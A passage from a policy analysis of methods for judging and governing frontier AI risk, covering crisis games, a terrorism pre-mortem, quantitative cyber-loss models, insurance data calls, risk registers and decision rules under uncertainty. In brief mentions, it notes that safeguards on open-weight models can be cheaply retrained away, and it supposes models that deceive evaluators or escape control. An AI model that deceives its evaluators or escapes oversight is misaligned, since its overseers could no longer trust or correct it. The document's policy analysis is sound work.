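Choosing only policies that work in every scenario tends to favour mild ones. In 2023 GO-Science identified three areas where policymakers were unlikely to regret acting: reducing bias, teaching AI skills and strengthening international collaboration. Few people oppose any of these. GO-Science instead listed the openness of models and the pace of development as trade-offs, and a law requiring AI testing affects both.

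### Crisis games

In a crisis game, officials have to decide what to do, whereas when they read a scenario they can assume that somebody would know. RAND, an American non-profit research institute, has run crisis games about AI under the name "Infinite Potential". The games use RAND's "Day After" method, in which a group faces a plausible crisis, discusses what it means and agrees on a response. A typical game lasts two hours and has ten to 16 players, many of them former officials, business people or AI specialists. Girven, who works on the games at RAND, counts 52 sessions of nine scenarios in about a year, and says the games are meant to prepare people rather than to predict events.

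Between October 2025 and February 2026, RAND ran 17 games in Europe or with European scenarios. In each, advances towards AGI had outpaced governance, and the players had to plan an immediate and a longer-term response. RAND combined the players' conclusions into a list of the capabilities and playbooks (agreed plans for who does what in a crisis) they thought Europe would need. The list covers what to prepare beforehand and which decisions are likely to matter most once a crisis begins.

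RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a separate set of three exercises that show how a game can expose a weakness in a plan. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. In the first round, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model with government backing, to carry out large numbers of cyberattacks, and the ministers had some power over its developer. That power became useless in the second round, when a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The testing law has the same weakness in Open Frontier, but officials may remember it better after losing control of a simulated crisis than after reading a table.

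In RAND's seven American games about "societal warfare", China exploited anger over AI and job losses through an information campaign, then turned to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. *Infinite Potential*, the report on these games, found that players struggled to establish who was responsible in time to respond. State and local officials might also face the attacks first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

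Another 26 games covered economic disruption. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on them recommends that governments learn to evaluate frontier AI themselves instead of relying on what developers tell them. It also recommends monitoring the labour market in real time and approving emergency spending powers in advance. Players could not agree on how to handle competition with China, because adopting AI faster might cause unrest at home and adopting it more slowly might mean losing an economic lead.

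### What a game can and cannot show

Games are good at revealing gaps because players have to try to act. If a minister wants to shut down a model and nobody in the room can name a law that allows it, officials can check afterwards whether one exists. They can also check whether a state governor has a contact at the right federal agency. The answers are the same whether the crisis in the game has a 1% or a 50% chance of happening.

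But players may be wrong about what exists, because former officials may not know about a recent law and two hours is too short to look everything up. In the economic games, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes from each session before staff reviewed the results, so a small point from one game could easily get lost. A government should therefore verify each gap that the games identify.

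Crisis games cannot show how likely a crisis is, because their designers assume one from the start. RAND reports that players in nearly every economic game warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining and unemployment schemes could respond. The designers had told the players that AI was disrupting the economy, so the 26 warnings are not independent evidence that mass unemployment is coming. Payroll records are much better evidence of what is happening to jobs, and so far they show no general loss.

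Games that leave the outcome open have the same limitation. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) draws on 43 sessions over four years of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players explore possible AI futures. It reports that AI races were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial for reducing catastrophic risks, and that corporate and national interests were hard to align. As an invented example, if 30 of the 43 games had ended in disaster, the 70% rate would describe how those players behaved under those rules. Making cooperation easier in the game, or inviting diplomats instead of engineers, could change that rate without making the real world any safer.

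In games about a race between two national AI programmes, *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players' recommendations also depended on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Organisers could record those beliefs before the game starts, so that they can tell whether two groups disagree about the best response or about the situation.

A government could learn more by adding a comparison group. It could recruit 20 groups of officials, give ten of them, chosen at random, the emergency power in the SAFE plan, and have all 20 play the same crisis. If the groups with the power contained the fictional attack sooner, that would be modest evidence that the power helps in a crisis of that kind. With ten groups on each side, the experiment could detect only a large difference, and it would not show how often such a crisis happens.

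### The Harvard pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, participants assume that something has already gone badly wrong and work backwards to the causes. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method for business projects. When a group asks whether a plan might fail, members with doubts often keep quiet out of loyalty. A pre-mortem asks everyone to explain a failure, so they are all expected to point out flaws.

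Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center applied the idea to AI and terrorism in October 2026. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* interviews one of them, the computer scientist Stephen Casper. The researchers imagined an AI-enabled terrorist incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. They chose these thresholds because some frontier AI laws use similar ones. The thresholds are far below the million deaths in the MIT panel's definition of catastrophe, so the two studies' conclusions concern different dangers.

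Working backwards, they concluded that the incident would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. The developer of a closed model controls all access to it. The developer can also remove dangerous biology from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor its inputs and outputs, and block suspicious users. Casper says these measures are imperfect but together protect a model very well against consistent misuse.

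Most of that protection disappears once a developer publishes the weights. Casper puts the cost of retraining an open model to remove its safeguards at a few thousand dollars at most. Attackers may not have to do this themselves, since he says anyone can find about 15,000 models on Hugging Face with their safeguards already removed. Most of those models, however, are probably too weak to help much with a serious attack.

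The analysis suggests changing the testing law so that evaluators test an open-weight model both as released and after spending a few thousand dollars on removing its safeguards. Testing it only as released shows how well the safeguards work for users who leave them in place, which a terrorist would not do. For a closed model, evaluators should concentrate on whether the developer's monitoring works, because monitoring is a real barrier to misuse of closed models.

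Casper also says that open models reliably stay about six months behind closed ones, so he expected an open model to match the hacking skills of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. On the same assumption, an open model would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September, by about March 2027. Anyone can check these dates. If the lag holds, defenders will have roughly six months after each new closed model to repair the flaws it can find. GO-Science assumes a lag of around 18 months in Transformation Economy, which would give defenders three times as long.

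The researchers assumed the attack at the start, so the pre-mortem does not show how likely it is. Casper says that "something's eventually going to happen" and sees credible risks within months or a year or two, if not already. Neither statement includes a probability that a minister could use for a three-year plan. If the chance is a constant 5% a year, an attack is about 92% likely within 50 years but only 14% likely within three. At 50% a year, it is 87.5% likely within three. An attack would be likely eventually at either rate, but the two rates would justify very different budgets.

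## Quantitative risk models and government risk registers

Scenarios, games and pre-mortems describe what could go wrong. A finance ministry dividing one budget between cyber defence, flood barriers and vaccines also needs to know roughly how much each danger is likely to cost. Risk analysts usually split a harm into parts that are easier to estimate than the whole, then multiply the estimates.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

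The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing booklet that preceded a longer 2026 report with the Future of Life Institute, divides risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, as is common in national security. Threat is who might act, and with what intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability is where systems could fail or be misused because of technical flaws or weak institutions. Consequence is what happens after a failure, including how far the harm spreads and how long it lasts.

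In the booklet's cyber example, AI affects threat, vulnerability and consequence. It reduces the time, cost and expertise an attack needs, it helps attackers deceive more people with tailored messages, and a small breach can spread through connected systems. The chain from capability to outcome can be divided the same way. Capability, access and use are part of the threat, exposure and safeguards are part of the vulnerability, and the outcome is the consequence.

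The booklet contains no numbers, but they are easy to add. Expected loss is the sum of possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. For one kind of attack it is roughly

expected loss per year = serious attacks per year × chance that each succeeds × loss per success

All the figures in this illustration are invented.

| Situation | Attacks per year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected loss per year |
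|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 | 2% | $500 million | $200 million |
| Attackers use AI | 40 | 3% | $500 million | $600 million |
| Defenders use it too | 40 | 1% | $500 million | $200 million |

AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate by half, so the expected loss triples. The last row shows a benefit of AI. If defenders use it to find and repair flaws, and the success rate falls to 1%, the expected loss returns to its original level even with twice as many attempts.

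An expected loss is an average, and the loss in any given year can be very different. The first row assumes an average of 0.4 successful attacks a year, so about two years in three would have no loss and the others would cost $500 million or more. In the second row, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year is about 70%. A government that set aside exactly the expected loss every year would have too much in some years and far too little in others.

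### How errors multiply

Suppose each of the three factors could be three times too high or three times too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, because it would be bad luck for all three to be wrong in the same direction. The likely error in the product is then

3^√3 ≈ 6.7

or about sevenfold each way. The $600 million could plausibly be anything from $90 million to $4 billion. If all three factors are at their extremes, the error is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27-fold, and the range runs from $22 million to $16 billion.

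Assuming independence is optimistic here, because an analyst who has underestimated a model's hacking skill has probably underestimated both the number of attempts and the success rate. That pushes the error towards 27-fold.

Multiplying the best guesses also tends to underestimate the expected loss. Suppose the true figure is equally likely to be above or below $600 million. The high end of the range is $3.4 billion above that figure and the low end only $510 million below it, so the average of the possible losses is well above $600 million. If each threefold range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the expected loss is about $1.2 billion.

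Ratios are more reliable than totals. The claim that AI triples the loss can be true whether the starting figure is $20 million or $2 billion, so a minister can use it to help decide which kinds of attack to worry about first. Judging whether a $100 million defence programme is worth buying requires an estimate of the total loss.

### A published model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has made the most detailed public attempt to put real figures into such a model. Its paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

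Their fully worked example is ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files, and in this case also steal them, to demand payment. The victims are firms with yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million. Without useful AI, the estimate is

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Murray and colleagues calculated the 6.4% by estimating the chance of success at each step of the attack, using a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and multiplying these chances together. Some steps are easy, such as gathering the victim's files (90%) or encrypting them (80%), but an attacker must succeed at every step and usually fails.

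The other figures depend heavily on judgement. Three methods of estimating attempts per group gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and the researchers chose 200 because they trusted the staff-time calculation most. They put the number of groups at ten, with a plausible range of one to 40. As a check, they scaled up the model's ransoms to the whole criminal market and got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. The match supports the total more than the separate factors, since twice as many groups attacking half as often would give the same total.

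Adding AI is the hardest step because no data link a test score to the number of ransomware gangs. SaferAI's earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), argues that the first risk models for AI therefore have to rely on expert judgement, and cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of it for power plants. The comparison makes AI risk models look better grounded than they are, because nuclear engineers can combine their judgement with decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail.

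Murray and colleagues used two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, and asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached, nine took part, and each had to supply about 50 estimates for the small-firm ransomware model. For the other eight models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware model, with the following results.

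| AI available to the attackers | Low estimate (5th percentile) | High estimate (95th percentile) | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of October 2025 | $8.8 million a year | $1.75 billion a year | 199 |
| Solves even the hardest tasks in both tests | $30 million a year | $2.9 billion a year | 96 |

The most likely value in the first row, $103 million, is the peak of a lopsided distribution, while the $102 million figure without AI is a simple product of best guesses. Because these are different statistics, their similarity does not show that AI made no difference.

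The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated ones, sometimes more than ten times larger. The two groups nearly agreed on probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When three such quantities are multiplied together, estimates that are each 70% too low give a total that is 97% too low. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth, and the humans also made mistakes. One gave an estimate three times lower than the starting value, apparently without noticing.

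The AI of 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine models and lowered it in the other two, which cover ransomware against large firms and state espionage. The simulated experts' explanation, that unreliable tools might hinder a skilled attacker, is possible. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those of the starting estimates. This cuts off the high values that raise an average, so part of the apparent fall is an artefact of the method.

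The first row of the table is also out of date. Murray and colleagues took 55% as the best score on Cybench, but AI systems had reached 82% by the end of 2025. The second row is probably a better guide to late 2026, but the table has no row for systems that can do more than the hardest task in the tests.

The models assume that attackers can get round every safeguard and that defenders do not respond, which biases the estimated loss upward. They also count only economic damage and may miss rare disasters that cost far more than a typical attack, which biases it downward. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which is sound advice given that the range spans a factor of 100 or more. A policymaker can still use the model to find where two experts disagree. If they agree on the success rate but differ tenfold on the number of gangs, she should pay for better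 police intelligence rather than another hacking test, which would not settle the disagreement.

Biological risk is harder to model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps the route from a model with dangerous capabilities, through the release of an agent such as a virus, to mass casualties, but assigns no probabilities. A controlled trial can estimate the ratio by which AI improves a novice's performance in the laboratory, but a risk model has to multiply that ratio by the number of existing attacks. Murray and colleagues note that for a type of attack that does not happen today, that number is zero, so the result is zero however large the uplift. A model of biological risk would need an absolute estimate of how many people would attempt an attack if they thought they could succeed, which no benchmark measures.

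### Pricing a disaster as terrorism insurers do

The loss from a catastrophe that has never happened is also hard to estimate. American insurers faced this problem with terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes adapting the US government's solution for AI.

Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program in 2002. Under the program, certain insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover and pay the first part of any claims, and the federal government pays most of the losses above a threshold. Since 2016 the Treasury has run a yearly "data call", in which it describes an imaginary attack and insurers estimate the cost. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017.

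In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over several data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury specifies the coordinates, the building types and how long the cloud service takes to recover. Each insurer then works out what it, the other insurers and the government would have to pay. An outside firm combines the answers and removes the companies' names. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, the total was more than $240 billion. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that the programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year and think a version for AI would be cheap relative to the information it provided.

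The proposal would fill a gap, because crisis games about AI often end with a list of powers that governments lack but no estimate of the financial damage. Insurers employ people who calculate such losses. If the Treasury sent them the crisis from one of RAND's games, or GO-Science's Take-Off scenario, ministers would at least learn which industries would have the largest insured losses.

But the exercise, like a crisis game, starts from an attack that has already happened, so it gives no probability for the $240 billion loss. The expected annual loss is $240 million if the chance of such an attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, but only $2.4 million if it is 1 in 100,000.

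Carpenter and colleagues also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. That would be true when insurers set premiums, because they have to judge how often they will pay. In a data call, however, insurers price whatever scenario the Treasury writes, so their answers can correct an inflated damage figure but cannot show that the scenario is far-fetched.

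Critics may object that an AI catastrophe, unlike a bomb in one city, could be global and set off other catastrophes. Carpenter and colleagues reply that insurers already know how to cost the damage from a biological weapon or a cyberattack, because the kinds of damage are the same whether or not AI was involved. This reply works well for malicious use but less well for mass unemployment or a system that escapes control, where much of the harm would fall on people with no insurance to claim on.

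The existing programme cannot be relied on to insure cyber risk as well. In a comment to the Treasury, FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that most cyberattacks on American companies probably do not count as terrorism, and recommends a separate federal scheme to share cyber losses with insurers. That objection concerns who pays after an attack, which the Treasury would not need to change to run a data call for AI.

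A working insurance market would also help estimate probabilities, because insurers who charge too little for a risk lose money. Such a market is still a long way off. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are, and that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. It recommends a federal database of AI incidents as the first step.

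Insurers also worry about many losses happening at once. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that many businesses depend on the same few AI developers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a claim this year. If the claims are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten, and rarely more than 20. If a single fault in a shared model would trigger every claim, there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 1,000. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but the shared fault could bankrupt the insurer.

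### What a risk register records

Governments keep lists of possible disasters. Britain's National Risk Register covers acute risks that would need an emergency response, such as floods, pandemics and attacks on the power supply. For each one, officials write a *reasonable worst case*, a severe but plausible version of the event that leaves out the most extreme possibilities. They estimate how likely that version is and how much harm it would do, score both from 1 to 5, and plot the scores on a grid.

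The method suits emergency planning. A health official can check whether hospitals would have enough beds in the reasonable worst case, and departments can compare very different dangers on one page. However, the result describes only one bad version of the event, without the milder and more extreme ones, so it is not an expected loss.

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, lists AI among 26 chronic risks, which are long-term challenges that gradually weaken the economy, society or national security. Officials found that the usual estimates of probability and impact work less well for such risks, so they used scenarios and workshops instead. They also warned that chronic risks can make acute ones more likely and more serious. In one example, AI-designed ransomware leads to more attacks while firms cannot hire enough people to defend themselves.

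Much of AI's effect should therefore appear on the grid as a change in other risks, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure. Grids show such changes poorly because each score covers a wide band. For example, a grid might have one likelihood band from 1% to 5%, the next from 5% to 25%, and one impact band for all losses in the billions of pounds.

| Risk | Chance | Loss | Likelihood band | Expected loss |
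|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | £1.1 billion | 5–25% | £66 million |
| B | 4% | £9 billion | 1–5% | £360 million |

Risk A ranks higher on the grid, although B's expected loss is more than five times as large. If AI then doubles the chance of A to 12%, A stays in the same position, so a minister who compares this year's grid with last year's will not see the increase.

The highest band causes a different problem because it has no upper limit. If it starts at 1,000 deaths, an accident that kills 2,000 people gets the same score as a pandemic that kills two million. The catastrophes that worry AI specialists most would all be in that band.

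A grid also plots each risk separately. If AI makes attacks on hospitals, banks and water companies more likely at the same time, officials may raise each risk's score by one point. The grid would not show that all three attacks could happen in the same week, leaving the victims to compete for the same repair teams.

### The two-year warning

Some official warnings give a likelihood without placing the risk on a grid. On 3 November 2026 the NCSC, Britain's cyber defence agency, said the country should prepare for an AI-powered cyberattack on its critical infrastructure within two years. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that the NCSC considers a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware "highly likely" by 2028 and thinks China is best placed to use AI against such targets.

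British intelligence analysts normally use "highly likely" to mean a probability of about 80% to 90%. If the NCSC used the phrase the same way for a two-year period, and the yearly risk is constant, the probability over three years is between 91% and 97%. The policymaker can treat the event as almost certain and spend her time on other questions.

A policymaker would most want to know how bad the attacks would be. The warning covers power stations, airports and hospitals, but it could be fulfilled by either an attack that closed a hospital's booking system for an afternoon or one that cut power to a city. She would also want to know how many of these attacks criminals would have carried out without AI. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that AI had not created new ways to attack, but would let attackers find and exploit long-neglected weaknesses on a far larger scale. In the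 SaferAI models' terms, he expects AI to raise both the number of attempts and their success rate, but his warning gives no figure for either.

The NCSC's language looks stronger than it did a year and a half ago. City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure* quotes an NCSC director who, in May 2025, saw a "realistic possibility" that AI would make critical systems more vulnerable within two or three years. Analysts use that phrase for a chance of just under 50%. Being more vulnerable and suffering an attack are different events, so the change in wording does not show that the NCSC's estimate of either has doubled.

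Horne's diagnosis does help in choosing a remedy. If the danger comes from old flaws, replacing outdated systems protects against attackers whether or not they use AI, so the money is not wasted if the forecast is wrong. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* lists about £314 million of new British spending, including £70 million for a centre that tracks vulnerabilities and £120 million for the AI Security Institute. Neither the spending plans nor the warning includes an estimate of how much loss the money should prevent.

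### Limits on tolerable risk

A risk estimate does not determine how much risk to accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that safety standards call for organisations to set their criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before analysing the risk. Otherwise a developer can look at the result and then declare it acceptable.

Older industries have numerical limits or targets. The units differ, so the rows in this table are not directly comparable.

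| Setting | Event | Limit or target |
|---|---|---|
| British workplaces | Death of an individual worker | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| British industrial hazards | Death of an individual member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| A major British industrial site | One accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| American nuclear reactors | Severe damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 a year |
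| Large passenger aircraft | A system failure that would destroy the aircraft | 1 in a billion per flight hour |

British regulators require a company to keep reducing a risk even when it is below their limit, until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They consider a risk low enough to need little further attention only when it is about one in a million a year for an individual. The limit is stricter for members of the public than for workers, who know about the danger and are paid to accept it.

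Supporters of similar limits for AI can point out that developers' current rules mostly depend on capability. If a model scores above a set level on a test, the company adds safeguards. Murray and colleagues object that nobody can tell from this how much the safeguards reduce risk or whether they are enough. They think governments could agree more easily on a limit to expected harm. The Federation of American Scientists likewise finds no clear baseline for acceptable performance in high-risk settings. A numerical limit would also put the burden on the developer to show that a system was safe enough to release.

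Applying a risk limit to AI is difficult, first because someone has to choose what it covers. The LEAP panel's forecasts imply roughly a 4% chance each year, until 2031, of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, which is about 200 times the British limit for an accident that kills 50. But the British limit applies to a single site, and a thousand sites that each just met it would together have about an 18% chance of such an accident every year. A fair rule for AI would have to specify whether the limit applies to each model, each developer or the whole industry, and that choice could determine whether anyone meets it.

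The estimates are also far too uncertain to compare with a precise limit. Suppose a regulator allowed AI-assisted ransomware against small firms to cause an expected loss of $500 million a year. The simulated experts' range for the AI of 2025 ran from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, so the same study could support a developer's claim that its model passed and a critic's claim that it failed. A clean record would not help, because by the rule of three it would take 15,000 years without an accident to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 5,000 a year. Aircraft engineers can instead test components separately and use what they know about how metal fails, but attackers are harder to predict because they change their methods when a defence works.

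A limit that considers only harm could also rule out a system that does more good than harm. If a diagnostic model contributed to ten deaths a year through errors but prevented 500, a strict ceiling of five deaths would rule it out and lead to 490 more deaths a year overall. Regulators in other industries deal with this by weighing the benefits when they decide how much further to reduce a risk.

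Numerical limits are most practical for events that happen often enough to count. A regulator could require that an agent take an unauthorised action in fewer than one in 10,000 test runs, and a developer could show this with 95% confidence after about 30,000 independent runs without a failure. For a catastrophe, the regulator would have to judge the developer's reasoning instead. It could ask for each factor in the developer's risk estimate, the evidence behind it, and how large an error in it would push the total over the limit.

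## Choosing a policy when the probabilities are disputed

A regulator who has good estimates of a risk still has to decide how to weigh a small chance of disaster against a large chance of modest gains. To do this, she needs a decision rule, which ranks policies by their possible results. People who agree on the facts can still choose different policies if they use different rules.

Suppose Congress has three options. It can wait to pass any new law until frontier AI has done serious harm. It can impose strict limits now, such as a cap on the computing power any developer may use to train a model. Or it can introduce staged duties, starting with incident reports and outside tests, and keep stronger powers in reserve. The scores in this table are invented. Each score is the net result for the country in arbitrary points, including effects after 2029. It depends on how fast AI progresses during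 the planning period.

| Policy | Progress is slow | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 10 | 6 | −40 |
| Strict limits now | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Staged duties | 8 | 8 | −6 |

Waiting works best if progress is slow, because firms pay no compliance costs and there is little harm to prevent. If progress accelerates, harm occurs before a law takes effect. Strict limits avoid that harm but give up many of the benefits in the other two futures.

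### Highest expected value

The standard rule in economics is to multiply each score by its probability, add the results and choose the policy with the highest total. With probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, staged duties score 0.5 × 8 + 0.4 × 8 − 0.1 × 6 = 6.6. Here are the totals for three people with different beliefs.

| Probabilities (slow / continues / accelerates) | Waiting | Strict limits | Staged duties |
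|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 19% / 1% | **8.7** | 2.4 | 7.9 |
| 50% / 40% / 10% | 3.4 | 2.6 | **6.6** |
| 10% / 30% / 60% | −21.2 | **1.4** | −0.4 |

Choosing the policy with the highest expected value uses everything the policymaker knows, including how likely each future is. A government makes thousands of decisions about roads, medicines and flood barriers, and if its probabilities are about right, following this rule each time should give the best total over the long run.

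The parties disagree about the probabilities for frontier AI, and a country may go through an acceleration only once, so good and bad luck have no chance to even out. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes maximising expected value as poorly suited to such problems.

Defenders of the rule can reply that a minister who refuses to state a probability still acts as if she had one. On these scores, waiting beats staged duties only if the chance of acceleration is below about 5.6%, and strict limits beat them only if it is above 40%. Staged duties score highest between those figures, however the remaining probability is split between the other two futures, so a senator who puts the chance at 10% and another who puts it at 35% can both vote for them.

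### Best worst case

A policymaker who distrusts all the probabilities can ignore them and compare only the worst result of each policy. The worst results are −40 for waiting, 0 for strict limits and −6 for staged duties, so she would choose strict limits. This method is the strict form of the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration of 1992 has a milder form, which says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage.

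According to the philosopher John Rawls, the worst-case rule makes sense when the decision-maker cannot estimate the probabilities, she cares little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could lead to results she could hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner later used these conditions to defend a limited precautionary principle. The conditions fit best if "accelerates" means a real chance of human extinction, since a few more points of prosperity would then look trivial.

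Outside such cases, the rule ignores too much information. It would pick strict limits even if the chance of acceleration were one in a million. Its choice also depends on who imagined the worst future. If an opponent of strict limits added a fourth future, in which the limits let a hostile state build the most powerful AI first, for a loss of 50 points, the rule would reject the limits. A defender of the rule can require a credible mechanism for every future on the list, but people who disagree about AI will also disagree about which mechanisms are credible.

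*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) presents a version of the rule that depends less on imagination. In its model, a firm learns privately whether its technology is harmful and prefers to continue for longer than society would like. The regulator does not know what the firm will learn or how quickly. The policy with the best guaranteed outcome lets the firm experiment freely up to a hard limit. Under a tax alone, a firm that has seen no disaster may become just optimistic enough to continue when a regulator with the same evidence would stop.

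Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) adds learning that comes simply from the passage of time. They prove that an adaptive speed limit then gives the regulator the best guarantee. This is a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, which she changes as she learns more. In their model, it is also the only policy with that guarantee that she would still want to follow later. But their worst case covers only what the firm knows and wants. The regulator still needs her own probability that the technology is harmful, so an optimist and a pessimist would set different speed limits.

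### Smallest maximum regret

Regret is the gap between a policy's score in a given future and the best score available in that future. If progress is slow, the best available score is 10 and strict limits score 2, so strict limits have a regret of 8. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

| Policy | Slow | Continues | Accelerates | Largest regret |
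|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Strict limits now | 8 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Staged duties | 2 | 0 | 6 | **6** |

This rule selects staged duties. Like the worst-case rule, it needs no probabilities, but it also counts lost benefits as mistakes. That makes it attractive to a legislator who expects criticism whichever way she errs.

A flaw in the rule is that adding a losing option can change the choice between the others. Suppose someone proposes a government takeover of the AI laboratories, which would score −10, −8 and 4. The best result under acceleration rises from 0 to 4, so the largest regret of staged duties rises from 6 to 10, while that of strict limits stays at 8. The takeover loses, with a largest regret of 20, but its inclusion switches the choice from staged duties to strict limits.

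A legislature can reduce the problem by agreeing on a list of serious options before anyone calculates regrets. Even then, regrets are more useful for finding the biggest possible mistakes than for choosing between policies with regrets of 6 and 8.

### What happens when the scores change

The choice of rule often matters less than the scores, which are as open to dispute as the probabilities. Each row of this table after the first changes one of the original assumptions. The expected values use probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%.

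| Change | Highest expected value | Best worst case | Smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Staged | Strict | Staged |
| Waiting scores −5 under acceleration, because companies contain most of the harm | Waiting | Strict | Waiting |
| Staged duties score −20 under acceleration, because models deceive the evaluators | Staged | Strict | Strict |
| Staged duties score only 4 in the first two futures, because compliance is expensive | Waiting | Strict | Staged |
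| Strict limits score −10 under acceleration, because development moves abroad | Staged | Staged | Staged |

In the last row, even the most cautious rule leads to rejecting strict limits. Supporters of such limits therefore have to show that the limits would work, which they cannot do by arguing about how bad the danger is.

The −40 also depends on a value judgement about how many points of prosperity a disaster should offset. If the right figure is −400, even the optimist who gives acceleration a 1% chance should prefer staged duties, by 7.9 to 5.1.

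### Robust decision making

These rules all choose from a fixed list of policies. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making partly to improve the list. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes the method as using computers to stress-test strategies over a very large number of plausible futures instead of trying to predict one.

The aim is to find a robust policy, meaning one that performs acceptably across many plausible futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. The participants first agree on their goals, the options, the main uncertainties and a model that connects them. Analysts then run each option through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for what the failures have in common. They change the option to fix that weakness, test it again, and finally show the decision-makers which trade-offs remain.

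Helgeson gives an example of the same logic from Boston's water supply. The planners wanted at least a 95% chance of meeting demand in any year. Analysts worked backwards to find the combinations of temperature and rainfall under which the existing reservoirs would miss that target. Climate scientists then had to judge only whether the future would be "too dry" in this sense, which is much easier than forecasting the region's whole climate.

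Staged duties can similarly be improved by raising their lowest score, the −6 under acceleration. Congress could add an emergency power that takes effect only after a trigger, which is an event or measurement agreed in advance. Suppose the power lowers the score by one point in each of the first two futures, because some investors dislike the threat, but raises the third by four. The scores become 7, 7 and −2, and the largest regret falls from 6 to 3. The pessimist with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60% now prefers the amended duties to strict limits, by 1.6 to 1.4. The optimist still prefers waiting, by 8.7 to 6.9, but two of the three people can now vote for the same bill even if they disagree about every probability.

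Critics can object that the method moves the disputed judgements elsewhere, because somebody still has to decide which futures are plausible and what counts as acceptable. A minister may also mistake success in 900 of 1,000 computer runs for a 90% chance of success, just as readers may treat every scenario as equally likely. Grouping futures hides differences, since a group labelled "accelerates" could include both a well-managed boom and a catastrophe. Water engineers understand how rain fills a reservoir, but nobody has a comparably reliable model of how a testing law changes what AI developers do.

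Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, criticises the alternative more than he answers these objections. He argues that analysis built on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when surprises are certain. A better defence of the method is that participants can see the disputed assumptions and replace them with their own. It is less clear whether the method leads to better decisions in practice, and his 2019 chapter lists more extensive evaluation of its effectiveness as future work. For frontier AI, a small model that legislators can understand is probably safer than a large one that looks more scientific than it is.

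### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

So far we have assumed that Congress chooses once, with no chance to learn more first. But it can often wait for more evidence, and waiting is more valuable when one of the options is hard to undo.

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a new model. There is a 90% chance that this does no serious harm and brings 10 points of benefit, and a 10% chance that attackers use the model to do 50 points of damage. Publishing now has an expected value of

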